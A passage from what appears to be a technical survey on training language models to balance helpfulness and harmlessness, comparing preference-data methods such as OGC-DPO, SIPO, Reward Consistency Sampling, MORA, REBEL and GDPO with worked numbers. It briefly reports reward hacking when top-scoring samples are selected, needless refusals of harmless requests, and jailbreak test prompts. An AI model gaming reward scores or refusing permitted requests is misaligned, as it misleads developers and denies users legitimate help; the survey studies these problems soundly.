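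They also ask how to fill the gaps with the fewest new examples. One example can count towards several patterns, so if the data lacked both 11X and X11, each new 111 answer would help with both. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so they use a greedy approximation. Even listing the gaps can take exponential time, as the number of possible patterns grows from 27 with three yes-or-no objectives to 59,049 with ten.

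The developer chooses the threshold. Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30 examples per group, a statistical rule of thumb that also fitted their experiments on criminal records. In those experiments, a classifier that did acceptably on a random test set could still do badly on minority groups, and adding data for those groups helped. But 30 answers may be far too few to teach a language model a new behaviour. In the earlier calculation, it took about 220 pairs just to estimate C's reward precisely.

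### When choosing labels as you go saves money

Labels are often the expensive part of collecting examples. A developer can decide in advance how many to buy for each objective, or use *adaptive sampling*, which chooses the next purchase based on the labels bought so far. According to learning theory, whether this saves labels depends on the goal.

*Multi-distribution learning* trains one model to minimize its worst loss across K tasks. Wegel and colleagues note that if the learner fixes the sampling in advance, this takes on the order of K·d_G/ε² labels, the same order as learning every trade-off. Adaptive sampling can reduce this number.

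The learner needs only one compromise, so it doesn't have to learn each task separately. If it may choose among models at random, the compromise with the lowest worst-task loss is also the best one for some mixture of the tasks. Most of the labels can therefore go to learning that mixture well, and the learner needs only rough checks of each task to find it. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an error of 0.05, ignoring constants, learning one task takes about 400,000 labels, while checking one model's error on a task takes about 400. Learning ten tasks separately would take about 4 million labels, so replacing most of that work with checks could save many labels.

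Wegel and colleagues prove that, in classification with zero-one loss, this saving disappears in the worst case if the learner needs a good model for every set of weights. Some sets put all the weight on a single task, so a rough check isn't enough for any task, and adaptive sampling does no better than fixed sampling.

A developer who wants one balance between helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore need fewer labels if they choose them adaptively, while one who wants users to set their own weights has less reason to expect that saving. But the theorem covers the worst case for classifiers, and particular language-model datasets may be easier.

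### One round of OGC-DPO

Vu and colleagues want a single model that improves on every objective, and train with equal weights. They treat each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate *query*, which costs one label. A round has four steps:

1. The current model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. The method estimates how much each possible label would change the model.
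3. It selects 300 queries, and the annotator judges each pair only on the chosen objective.
4. The new labels train the model and improve the estimates for the next round.

There are six rounds, so the total is 1,800 labels. In the first round, the method picks queries at random because it has no labels to base estimates on.

#### The residual

For a given pair, let q be the probability, implied by the model under DPO, that the first answer is better. Let p be the estimated probability that a label on one objective would favour that answer. A small add-on model for each objective supplies p. The DPO gradient for a label Y, which is 1 if the first answer wins and 0 otherwise, is (q − Y)h, where h is the gradient of the DPO gap. Averaged over the unknown label, it becomes

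$$(q-p)\,h$$

The *residual*, q − p, is large when the objective and the model assign very different probabilities to a label. If both assign equal probability to every label, the residual is zero, even though the label is as uncertain as possible.

At the start q is 0.5 for every pair. If the labels follow the preference model that DPO assumes, and the estimates are perfect, the residuals on the medicine prompt have these sizes:

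| Pair | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| B and C | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The method would compare C with A on harmlessness and with B on helpfulness, the two comparisons that C usually wins. This is the opposite of the situation in the 2022 data. Buying one label instead of two thus keeps some information about how large a difference is, which a full set of labels can lose.

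This advantage depends on labels that vary when two responses are close in quality. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward-model scores were so far apart that many simulated labels were nearly certain. On the phishing pair, the safe alternative would win on helpfulness almost every time, and the bare refusal would win on harmlessness 99.8% of the time. Both residuals would start near 0.5, so the method couldn't detect that one difference was much larger than the other. Vu and colleagues used the same formula for all three datasets, which made the labels almost certain on one and almost random on the other two.

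#### Avoiding repetition

Choosing the largest residuals alone would produce many near-duplicates. OGC-DPO therefore keeps a separate record, for each objective, of the gradient directions that its labels have covered. The score of a query is

$$|q-p|\,\sqrt{\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi}$$

Here φ is h compressed to 4,096 numbers and scaled to length one. The matrix V starts as the identity, and each query chosen for that objective adds (q − p)²φφᵀ to it. Twelve earlier queries in exactly the same direction, each with a residual of 0.5, would halve the score. Each objective has its own V, so the same pair can still score highly on another.

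Conflicting pairs tend to score high. If one objective favours the first answer with probability 0.9 and the other objective favours it with probability 0.1, at least one residual is 0.4 or more, whatever the model has learned. In the experiments, conflicting pairs made up 50% to 60% of those selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. The PKU-SafeRLHF share is close to what unrelated labels would give.

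A residual can be large even when the model can't resolve the conflict. The method may then keep collecting labels for A against B long after the model has nothing left to learn from them, until the coverage term lowers the score. MAESTRO's adversary has a similar weakness.

#### Results

Vu and colleagues compared OGC-DPO with random queries and two earlier methods. ActiveDPO picks pairs with new gradient directions, and APO picks pairs it is uncertain about. The table gives the average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF, then the reward on the weaker objective.

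| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.37 / 5.43 | 8.27 / 3.79 | 9.42 / 8.54 |
| ActiveDPO | 8.56 / 1.58 | 5.46 / 1.34 | 9.31 / 8.42 |
| APO | 8.61 / 1.96 | 7.87 / 5.30 | 8.98 / 7.64 |
| OGC-DPO | 10.72 / 6.74 | 8.71 / 7.66 | 9.66 / 9.13 |

OGC-DPO had the best average in all nine settings. With Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, ActiveDPO and APO improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, while OGC-DPO improved both. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, OGC-DPO led the best alternative by only 0.05 to 0.24 points on a 100-point scale, as would be expected if the labels were close to random.

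Random selection beat both earlier methods, ActiveDPO and APO, on average reward for all three models in the table. In each round, ActiveDPO and APO bought both labels for 150 pairs, while random selection and OGC-DPO spread 300 single labels over more pairs. Some of OGC-DPO's lead over the earlier methods may therefore come from buying labels separately. The saving from doing so depends on each label costing the same. An annotator who has already read both answers might judge a second objective at little extra cost, and Vu and colleagues acknowledge that counting pairs rather than labels would then be fairer.

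The amount of training also differed, because the number of steps depends on the largest number of labels any one objective received in a round. With two objectives, an even split of 300 labels gives 57 steps, while a split of 250 and 50 gives 96. ActiveDPO and APO always split the labels evenly, but OGC-DPO can split them unevenly.

The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the final answers, so part of the improvement may be specific to those models. As a more independent check, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of its initial version, and OGC-DPO came first in six of the nine settings. Human labels would probably be noisier than the simulated ones on PKU-SafeRLHF, given how often the BeaverTails crowdworkers disagreed.

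Some of the trained model's answers do look like C. When asked how to manipulate people psychologically, the Llama model trained with OGC-DPO declined but offered advice on listening and communication, while the versions trained with random selection and ActiveDPO only refused. An instruction-tuned model could probably write such answers already. But a model that wrote a careful answer only once in 10,000 tries would produce about two in the 18,000 answers sampled over six rounds.

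## Writing synthetic joint examples

If C, the careful and useful answer, appears in neither the existing data nor ordinary samples, a developer can write it or have a model write it. Even one such answer changes what training on the prompt can achieve.

### What a new answer changes

Suppose that A, the full figures, scored 0.8 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and that B, the refusal, scored 0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. C, which scores 0.9 on both, would beat A and B on both objectives. Adding C creates two new pairs, C against A and C against B. The objectives agree on these pairs, so every training step on them favours C, whatever the objectives' weights.

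The developer also controls the labels, which helps. With the original scores, the best policy at β = 0.1 produces C only 0.54% of the time. DPO ends up near that policy if the labels reflect the size of the difference, so that C wins about 60% of its comparisons. If the developer marks C as the winner every time, the loss keeps falling as C gains probability. C becomes as likely as A when the gap z reaches 0.1 × ln(5,000), or about 0.85, and training can continue past that point.

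With the original scores, though, no answer could beat both A and B on every objective, because each already has the maximum score on one. The developer needs a looser rule for ranking C above them.

Two pairs from Vu and colleagues show how much the choice of rule matters. In the phishing pair, the safe guidance scored 16.87 points higher than a bare refusal on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness. In the other pair, which responds to a request for a senator's home address, the answer that gave an address scored 10.09 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 45.38 points lower on harmlessness.

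| Rule for the winner | C beats A | Safe guidance beats bare refusal | Address beats refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores higher on every objective | No | No | No |
| Loses by less than 1 point on any objective | Yes | No | No |
| Has the higher total | Yes | Yes | No |

The total gives a sensible result each time, but only because of how these reward models happen to be scaled. If the harmlessness scores were three times as large, the bare refusal would have the higher total in the phishing pair. A limit on losses has the same weakness, because one point is ten times C's deficit against A but only a sixth of the safe guidance's deficit.

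### Revising the model's own answers

Li and colleagues use the strict rule. Their method, SIPO, rewrites a model's answers until one beats both members of a conflicting pair:

1. Train one specialist for each objective with DPO.
2. Sample new answers to the prompt by combining the specialists with MOD, at several different weights.
3. Have a model suggest three improvements to each answer, then rewrite the answer to follow them.
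4. Score all the candidates and keep those that beat both original answers on every score. If several pass, take the one with the highest average.
5. Pair the chosen answer with each of the originals, and train every specialist on both pairs.

The specialists now train on the same labels, so their updates no longer cancel when a developer combines them. The loss in the last step also includes a term that directly raises the new answer's probability.

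The scores in the fourth step come from the two specialists and four blends of their parameters. Li and colleagues use each model's implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from its probabilities. Their published formula omits the reference model's probability, which may be an error in the write-up. As written, the formula would favour short answers, because every extra token makes an answer less probable.

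Li and colleagues ran this method on 2,500 conflicting pairs from BeaverTails and got 2,102 usable answers. On HelpSteer, with correctness and verbosity as the objectives, they got 369 from 582 pairs. They combined the retrained specialists with MOD and report a better Pareto front than every comparison method on both datasets. On BeaverTails, the average gains were 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. Most of the gain over MOD alone on that dataset was in helpfulness.

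The new answers did not always meet the rule that had selected them. Reward models from outside the procedure scored the BeaverTails answers as much more harmless than the originals, but on average 0.4 points less helpful than the originals that had won on helpfulness. Each new answer had beaten both originals on all six internal scores, so the filter evidently overrated some answers. Still, giving up a little helpfulness for a lot of safety is close to what C offers over A, and training on these answers worked. On HelpSteer, the new answers were better on both objectives, by 6% for correctness and 27% for verbosity.

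#### Which steps matter

Removing the revision step lowered the Pareto front, and replacing the filter with a random selection of the same number of revised answers lowered it further. On HelpSteer, the version without the filter fell below plain MOD at some weights.

Li and colleagues also varied the training pairs and got the worst results from further training on the original conflicting labels without the new answers. Pairing each new answer only with the original answer that an objective preferred did about as well as SIPO on BeaverTails but worse on HelpSteer.

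When they replaced the conflicting pairs with ones on which the objectives agreed, SIPO brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD with no extra training. This suggests that the gains from conflicting pairs didn't come simply from more training on polished answers, which should have helped here too.

The revisions can be superficial. One prompt asked what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The first answer proposed financial incentives to delay childbearing, among other policies. The review advised against restricting reproductive choices. The rewritten answer opened by saying that people have a right to make those choices without government interference, but then repeated the original proposals almost word for word, including the incentives and the aim of preventing the births.

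### Sampling until a pair agrees

Xu and colleagues skip the revision. Their method, Reward Consistency Sampling, draws eight new answers to each prompt and adds the original two, which gives ten candidates and 45 possible pairs. Reward models score every candidate on every objective, and the method keeps only the pairs in which one answer beats the other on all of them. From these it picks the pair with the largest gap, measured on the current objective when the model learns one objective after another, or in the weighted reward when it learns them together.

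The winner has to beat only one other candidate, not both originals. If the candidates on the medicine prompt were A, B and C, no pair would pass. But if they also included D, the careful-sounding answer with the wrong dose, C would pass against D. The method could therefore train on C without relaxing its rule, provided that C was among the samples and the reward models detected the error in D.

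Xu and colleagues tested the method the same way they tested their filter, on the harmlessness-trained Llama 3 model with prompts from UltraFeedback. The other rows of the table show results for the original pairs, a mixture of the harmlessness and helpfulness data, and new samples chosen by average reward alone.

| Training data | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
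| Mixture of both datasets | 76.53 | 63.72 |
| New samples, highest against lowest average reward | 74.57 | 66.88 |
| Reward Consistency Sampling | 84.42 | 71.13 |

The method scored 28 points higher on harmlessness than the original pairs and about one point lower on helpfulness. The new answers thus recovered most of the helpfulness lost with filtering alone. On HelpSteer2, the method beat the original pairs on both measures, by 84.15% to 71.24% on one and 62.85% to 60.24% on the other.

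An ablation on HelpSteer2 removed each half of the selection rule in turn. Without the consistency requirement, the harmless rate fell to 70.00% and the helpful rate rose to 69.56%. When a random consistent pair replaced the one with the largest gap, the harmless rate was 86.73% and the helpful rate was 55.04%. The consistency requirement therefore keeps the harmless rate high, and choosing the largest gap accounts for most of the helpfulness.

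#### How much the consistency rule adds

Choosing new samples with the consistency filter produced an average gain of 23.07 points over the original data when the model learned both objectives together. Choosing them by average reward alone gained 18.44 points in the same experiment. The two methods differ only in the filter, so it accounts for about 4.6 points, and most of the improvement comes from having new, scored answers.

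The training method matters too. In an earlier version of the paper, *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), using the new data with MODPO on UltraFeedback gave a higher score than the plain mixture of datasets on helpfulness (81.42% against 75.03%) but a lower one on harmlessness (65.00% against 69.42%).

Relaxing the rule predictably shifts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. With truthfulness as a third objective, dropping the helpfulness requirement had raised the harmless rate. Dropping the harmlessness requirement instead lowered the harmless rate from 62.1% to 55.2% and raised the helpful rate from 76.1% to 77.9%, while truthfulness hardly changed.

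#### Why failures are so rare

With eight new samples, the 2025 version reports that every prompt had a consistent pair for two objectives, and that 30 prompts had none for three. The later version adds conciseness as a fourth and more difficult objective, and finds that failures become rarer as the number of samples grows. (The two versions disagree about the existing data. The earlier one says that 40% of HelpSteer2 pairs fail the test, the later one 60%.)

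Chance alone would produce failure counts this low. If two objectives ranked ten answers independently, they would disagree on every pair only if one ranking were the exact reverse of the other, which has a probability of one in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million. With three independent objectives, the probability that no pair is ranked the same way by all three is about 0.15%, or 15 prompts in 10,000. So a pair on which the objectives agree is easy to find even when they are unrelated, and finding one is not evidence that the model often writes answers like C.

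### The cost of search

If the model gives a joint answer with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Probability of the answer | Found in 16 draws | Found in 64 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 96% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.64% | about 30,000 |

Search works well for an answer that the model gives once in 20 tries. The model gives C once in 10,000 tries, so drawing 64 samples instead of 16 makes almost no practical difference.

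Using eight GPUs, Xu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts in 15 minutes and then trained for 40 minutes, so the whole procedure took 1.38 times as long as training alone. At the same speed, sampling 10,000 answers to each prompt would take about 13 days, and sampling enough for a 95% chance of finding C would take about 39 days.

The draws also need scoring, and when good answers are rare, the scorer's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose the scorer accepts every C and wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000. If 5% of 10,000 draws are C, the scorer accepts 500 good answers and about 10 bad ones. If C's probability is 0.01%, it accepts about one good answer and 10 bad ones, so roughly nine in ten accepted answers are bad.

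### Making the answer more likely

Revision avoids this problem by sampling from a different distribution. From the prompt alone, the model writes C once in 10,000 tries. Given answer A, a list of its faults and an instruction to fix them, the model could write C much more often, because A already contains the figures and lacks only the caution. If the chance rose to 5%, at least one of 16 revisions would be C 56% of the time, and the scorer's mistakes would matter much less.

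Anthropic used revision for a similar purpose in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model trained to be helpful answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers against written principles and rewrote them. Anthropic then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers so that it would give such answers directly. SIPO's review step follows the same pattern, except that it compares each rewritten answer with the original answers before training on it.

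A stronger model may also write C more often. Xu and colleagues applied their sampling method to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. With its own answers, the model reached 80.76% harmless and 61.98% helpful. With answers from a larger Llama 3 model, it reached 90.38% and 65.09%. The scores don't show whether the larger model wrote answers that the smaller one almost never produces or just better versions of the usual ones.

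Answers generated by one model can also be used to train another. Mistral-7B scored 70.19% for harmlessness and 80.38% for helpfulness when trained on data generated by Llama 3, compared with 50.96% and 74.16% when trained on the original pairs. A developer can therefore run the search once and reuse the results.

None of this helps if the model doesn't know the right dose. Asking it to be more careful would then produce D, which is cautious but still has the wrong figures. A pharmacist could write C without any search, and would charge the same whether the model's chance of writing it was one in 20 or one in a billion. Li and colleagues rule out human writers as too expensive for large datasets, which is fair for thousands of conflicting pairs but less obviously true for a few dozen topics where the model keeps choosing between two bad answers.

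### Writing new prompts

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the prompt itself, rather than the search, limits how good any answer can be. They drew 16, 32 and 64 answers to each safety prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF. More than 30% of the answers received the lowest score for helpfulness, and drawing more didn't raise the scores.

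Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because drawing more samples from the same model should leave the share of answers at each score unchanged, whether or not a good answer exists. If good answers exist, more samples should instead raise the share of prompts with at least one. The training results are more informative. When Huang and colleagues built preference pairs from the samples and trained on both objectives together, the helpful win rate was 54.4% with 16 samples, 53.0% with 32 and 54.3% with 64. This flat result is consistent with a limit set by the prompt, but also with a model that writes the good answer once in 10,000 tries.

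Their method, MORA, finds prompts on which the model's answers score low for helpfulness, then has a language model merge each with a request of a different kind. A merged prompt might ask what dose of a medicine is dangerous and how to keep medicines away from children. The model being trained answers several versions, and MORA keeps those that produce both acceptable and unacceptable answers. It then selects the version with the largest difference in reward between the best acceptable answer and the worst unacceptable one, and uses those two answers as the preference pair.

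Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these examples. The trained Llama 3 model scored 96.54% for harmlessness and 79.13% for helpfulness. They report an average of 86.67%, but these two scores average 87.84%. Their table omits Reward Consistency Sampling, which scored 96.34% and 77.01% in Xu and colleagues' version of the experiment. Both papers give the same figures for the other methods, so MORA's lead over Reward Consistency Sampling is probably about two points in helpfulness and negligible in harmlessness.

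In another test, they added up to 5,000 merged examples to a fixed set of 10,000 safety examples. The helpful rate rose steadily to 73%, and the harmless rate stayed above 97%. They didn't add the same number of ordinary examples for comparison, so some of the increase may come from having more data.

Merging makes joint answers easier to write, partly because it changes the question. An answer can do reasonably well on both objectives by declining one half of the prompt and helping with the other. This is worth learning, but it doesn't supply C for the original question about the dose.

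#### Requests that only look harmful

Other synthetic prompts are close to what a model should refuse. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a system with three agents: a generator, a judge and a response writer. Its design draws on FalseReject, an earlier project on needless refusals. The generator starts with simple, safe requests that sound harmful and makes them more ambiguous. In the harder versions, either the intention or the action is harmless and the other is harmful or unclear, but the instructions require the request as a whole to remain harmless.

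These prompts address a different gap from the one on the medicine prompt. A full answer to a harmless request is already a joint example, so the hard part is recognising that the request is harmless rather than writing the answer. Training on these prompts should reduce needless refusals, but unless the training data also includes similar-looking requests that are harmful, a model could learn to ignore alarming wording.

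### When the filter is wrong

All these methods rely on automatic scores, and picking the highest-scoring answer tends to favour answers whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose ten answers are equally good, but the reward model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-scoring answer will lead the worst by about 0.31 on average, although there is no real difference to learn. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) measured this effect by comparing a reward model's scores with a separate measure of true reward, for up to 1,024 samples per prompt. When the number of samples was large, choosing the top-scoring answer consistently led to reward hacking, favouring answers with high scores over answers that were actually good.

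Xu and colleagues argue that their method resists such noise because it depends mainly on which answer scores higher, not on the exact scores. That is true of the consistency test but not of the next step, which uses the exact scores to find the largest gap. Four different reward models gave similar results on HelpSteer2, with harmless rates from 83.07% to 86.65% and helpful rates from 61.61% to 63.47%. This supports their claim for random errors, which would differ between the models, but the comparison would not reveal a bias that all four share.

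One likely bias is against C. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained only for harmlessness did best overall, except on tasks where a suitable answer should score higher than a refusal. A filter that relies on such a model could rank B well above C and discard the answers it is meant to find.

#### Who judges the result

If the same reward model filters the data and judges the trained model, the reward model's mistakes count as improvements. Li and colleagues avoided this by using outside reward models for the final scores, which is how they found the drop in helpfulness. But those reward models and BeaverTails come from the same research group, so they may reflect the same assumptions about what a safe answer looks like. Xu and colleagues filtered with reward models and used Llama Guard and GPT-4o as judges.

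In their sampling experiments, Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard to select answers that were safe enough to train on. They probably also used it to evaluate the final models, since the comparison figures match Xu and colleagues'. The harmless rates above 99% may therefore partly reflect what this classifier classifies as safe.

The choice of test prompts can matter more than the judge. Xu and colleagues' model scored 96.34% for harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, but 66.50% on WildJailbreak, whose prompts are designed to trick the model. It still beat two strong alternatives on WildJailbreak, which scored 59.85% and 53.50%. Neither test requires answers to be both careful and useful, so a developer who wants C still has to read the answers. Reading 20 of the accepted answers would be enough to notice if nine in ten were wrong.

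#### Loss of variety

Synthetic data may also be less varied, because the answers come from one model and the filter keeps those with similar scores. Xu and colleagues measured this with self-BLEU, which rises as texts share more wording. It was 0.932 for the original data, 0.949 for Reward Consistency Sampling and 0.955 for samples chosen by average reward. The loss of variety is small, and the consistency filter doesn't seem to be the cause.

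Even if a thousand answers use different words, they could all handle the conflict the same way, for example by adding a warning to an otherwise unchanged answer, as the revision about welfare did. To detect this, a developer would have to group the answers by how they resolve the conflict and count the groups.

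## Sampling from the model while it trains

A fixed set of synthetic answers becomes less like the model's own answers as training changes the model. *On-policy data* avoid this problem because they are sampled from the current version of the model. The developer samples answers, scores them, updates the model and samples again. If one update makes C, the careful and useful answer, slightly more likely, the next batch should contain more of it.

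### How a rare answer grows

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse several on-policy methods. The growth is easy to calculate for one of them, REBEL, which samples two answers to each prompt and adjusts the model until β times the change in their log-odds equals the difference in their rewards. The updated model becomes the reference model for the next round.

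Suppose a developer uses REBEL on the medicine prompt with equal weights, β = 0.1 and 1,000 sampled answers per round. C's reward is 0.9, while A (the full figures) and B (the refusal) each get 0.5. Each round in which C is sampled therefore multiplies its odds by e⁴, about 55. The table assumes C is sampled in every round.

| Round | C's probability at the start | Expected number of Cs | Chance of at least one C |
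|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.54% | 5 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 23% | 230 | almost 100% |
| 4 | 94% | 942 | almost 100% |

C's probability grows quickly once the first C is sampled, but nine times out of ten the first round contains only A and B. Their rewards are equal, so in the model with one logit per answer the update changes nothing, and C's probability is still 0.01% in the next round. The first C takes between ten and eleven rounds to appear on average, or about 625 rounds with 16 answers per round. If C's probability is exactly zero, it never appears.

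The growth also depends on updating the reference model. Three rounds of REBEL have the same effect as one round with β cut to a third. On-policy DPO keeps the original reference model, so if its labels follow the preference model that DPO assumes, its best policy is the same as before and gives C only 0.54% of the time. More sampling helps the model reach that policy but doesn't change it.

Kim and colleagues object to moving the reference model because the trained model eventually gives only the highest-scoring answer. On the medicine prompt, that would be good if the scores were right. But if the reward model gives 1.0 to D, the answer that sounds careful but gets the dose wrong, the ratio of D to C grows by a factor of e each round, and D is 20 times as common as C after three. In their test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo peaked at 43.8% after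 three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that subtracts some of the reward the model has already absorbed was still improving at round five, when it reached 44.1%.

### What the reference model has to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO on fixed pairs with reinforcement learning that samples from the model under the usual penalty.

DPO's guarantee requires *global coverage*, meaning that the reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. Reinforcement learning needs only *local coverage*, meaning that no model within a certain KL divergence of the reference model makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does. The penalty measures this same divergence.

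Song and colleagues prove that, without global coverage, DPO can fail even when the rewards it implies are almost correct on the answers in the data. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference model gives only two of them. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO underestimates the reward of both by 0.01. Each then gets about 90% of the probability it should have, and the missing 10% goes to the third answer, which might equally be C or D. This error doesn't change the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

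Reinforcement learning rules this out by applying the penalty to the model's own samples. An answer the reference model never gives would receive an infinite penalty, so the best policy never gives it. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained model stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β of the reference model, and local coverage over that range is enough. The shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the coverage constant times the reward model's typical error.

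The weaker condition makes no difference for C. With scores up to 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence from the reference model is 20, and a model that always gives C has a divergence of only 9.2. That model is within the local range, so the constant is 10,000 under either condition. The guarantee also compares the trained model only with the best policy under the penalty, so an online method can satisfy the guarantee without filling a gap in coverage.

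Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, runs DPO on the fixed pairs and computes the penalty on fresh samples. On summaries written by a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. The penalty can keep the model near its starting point, but HyPO doesn't score the fresh samples, so it can't reinforce a C that happens to appear.

They also show that DPO can favour an answer missing from the data if answers share features. In their example, three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the model's scores are linear in these features. Training on a preference for the second answer over the third also raises the first answer's score. This would not help C if its features lay halfway between those of A and B. C's score would then change by the average of the changes to A's and B's, so C could never gain on both.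 A language model isn't restricted to a linear rule, so it may do better.

### How much faster on-policy training can be

Kim and colleagues calculate how many labelled pairs each approach needs. Their measure of coverage, which can be written κ, compares how much answers vary under the best policy and under the model that supplies the samples. It is large when the samples rarely show a difference that matters to the best policy. To bring the model's parameters within ε of the best policy's, a learner that samples only from the starting model needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

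$$\frac{\kappa}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs. On-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ \kappa\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where R now limits how far the best policy's parameters are from the starting model's. If κ is 10,000, R is 10 and ε is 0.1, the expressions come to 1,000,000 and about 46,000, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

The saving arises because each updated model samples more informative answers for the next batch, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. But the proof requires every batch, including the first, to be larger than a threshold of about κ. On-policy training therefore doesn't make a rare answer easier to find in the first place, although it reduces the work of refining what is learned from the first batch.

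The result depends on strong assumptions. Labels must follow the true preferences and the preference model that DPO assumes. The model must be linear in known features and able to represent the best policy exactly, and answers from that policy must vary along every feature. Rewards must be bounded, and coverage must worsen in a regular way as the model gets farther from the best policy. The offline bound describes specially constructed hard cases, so training on a particular fixed dataset may work much better.

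Kim and colleagues have a variant that doesn't depend on κ. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution chosen in advance to cover every feature. Two rounds are then enough, with on the order of dR²/ε² labels for d features. Calculating the fixed distribution isn't feasible for real text, because it requires the features of every possible answer. Still, the result is a reason to put a few written Cs into the first batch rather than wait for the model to produce one.

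### From one reward to several

These theorems concern a single reward. A weighted sum of rewards with fixed weights is also a single reward, so the theorems apply to it if the labels compare weighted sums. Labels collected separately for each objective and then mixed may not fit the assumed preference model. Each set of weights also has its own best policy and its own κ, so good coverage for one set doesn't guarantee good coverage for another.

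A model can meet a guarantee about the weighted total and still fail on one objective. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and harmlessness 0.1, a shortfall of 0.05 in the total could be a loss of 0.5 in harmlessness.

Instead of adding the scores to get a single reward, a developer could multiply them, or reward only answers that pass a threshold on both.

### Sums, products and thresholds

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, shows the difference between these rewards. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Suppose a group on the medicine prompt contains A, B, C and E, where E is vague general advice that scores 0.5 on both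 objectives.

| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Sum | Product | 1 if both are at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full figures | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: careful answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 1 |
| E: vague advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The sum gives A, B and E the same total, so the total doesn't show that A failed on harmlessness and B on helpfulness. This hardly matters when C is in the group, because C's advantage is 1.5 under both the sum and the threshold and 1.43 under the product, while every other answer has a negative advantage.

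If a second A takes C's place, all four sums are 1 and all four threshold rewards are 0, so neither the sum nor the threshold gives any signal. The product still favours E, the only answer that scores above zero. Rewarding E could move the model towards C if it can write answers slightly better than E, or it could leave the model giving vague advice. In a group of only As and Bs, every product is zero, so the product gives no signal either.

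Under the usual penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy for the product of the scores gives C 25% of the time, against 0.54% for their equally weighted average. Using the sum of the scores instead of their average gives 23%, so nearly all of the product's improvement comes from a bigger gap between the rewards, which has the same effect as a smaller β.

### Normalising each reward separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify another way GRPO loses information. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second answer wins on both rewards or wins on one and ties on the other. GDPO, a method from NVIDIA, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so a win on both gives −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch.

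This also prevents the reward with the larger scale from dominating. If harmlessness scores were ten times as large, the sum would be 10 for B and 9.9 for C, so B, the refusal, would rank first. GDPO would still rank C first.

GDPO does not solve the problem of a group without C. At equal weights, a group of As and Bs still produces no update. Each answer passes exactly one of the two yes-or-no tests, so its score on the first test is 1 minus its score on the second. The normalised scores are therefore exact opposites and cancel in the sum. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO gives a useful signal for three such answers, but their scores cancel in the same way.

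Dividing by a small standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences. Harmlessness scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to assist people with dementia, treats this exaggeration as useful when the rare signal is a safety violation. But it criticises GDPO for making safety just one of five reward channels.

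In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy when trained with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Accuracy was scored from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so part of the gain may come from putting the two scores on a common scale.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. They also tried giving the length reward only when the answer was correct, which sets a threshold on correctness. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

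| Training | Correct (%) | Too long (%) |
|---|---|---|
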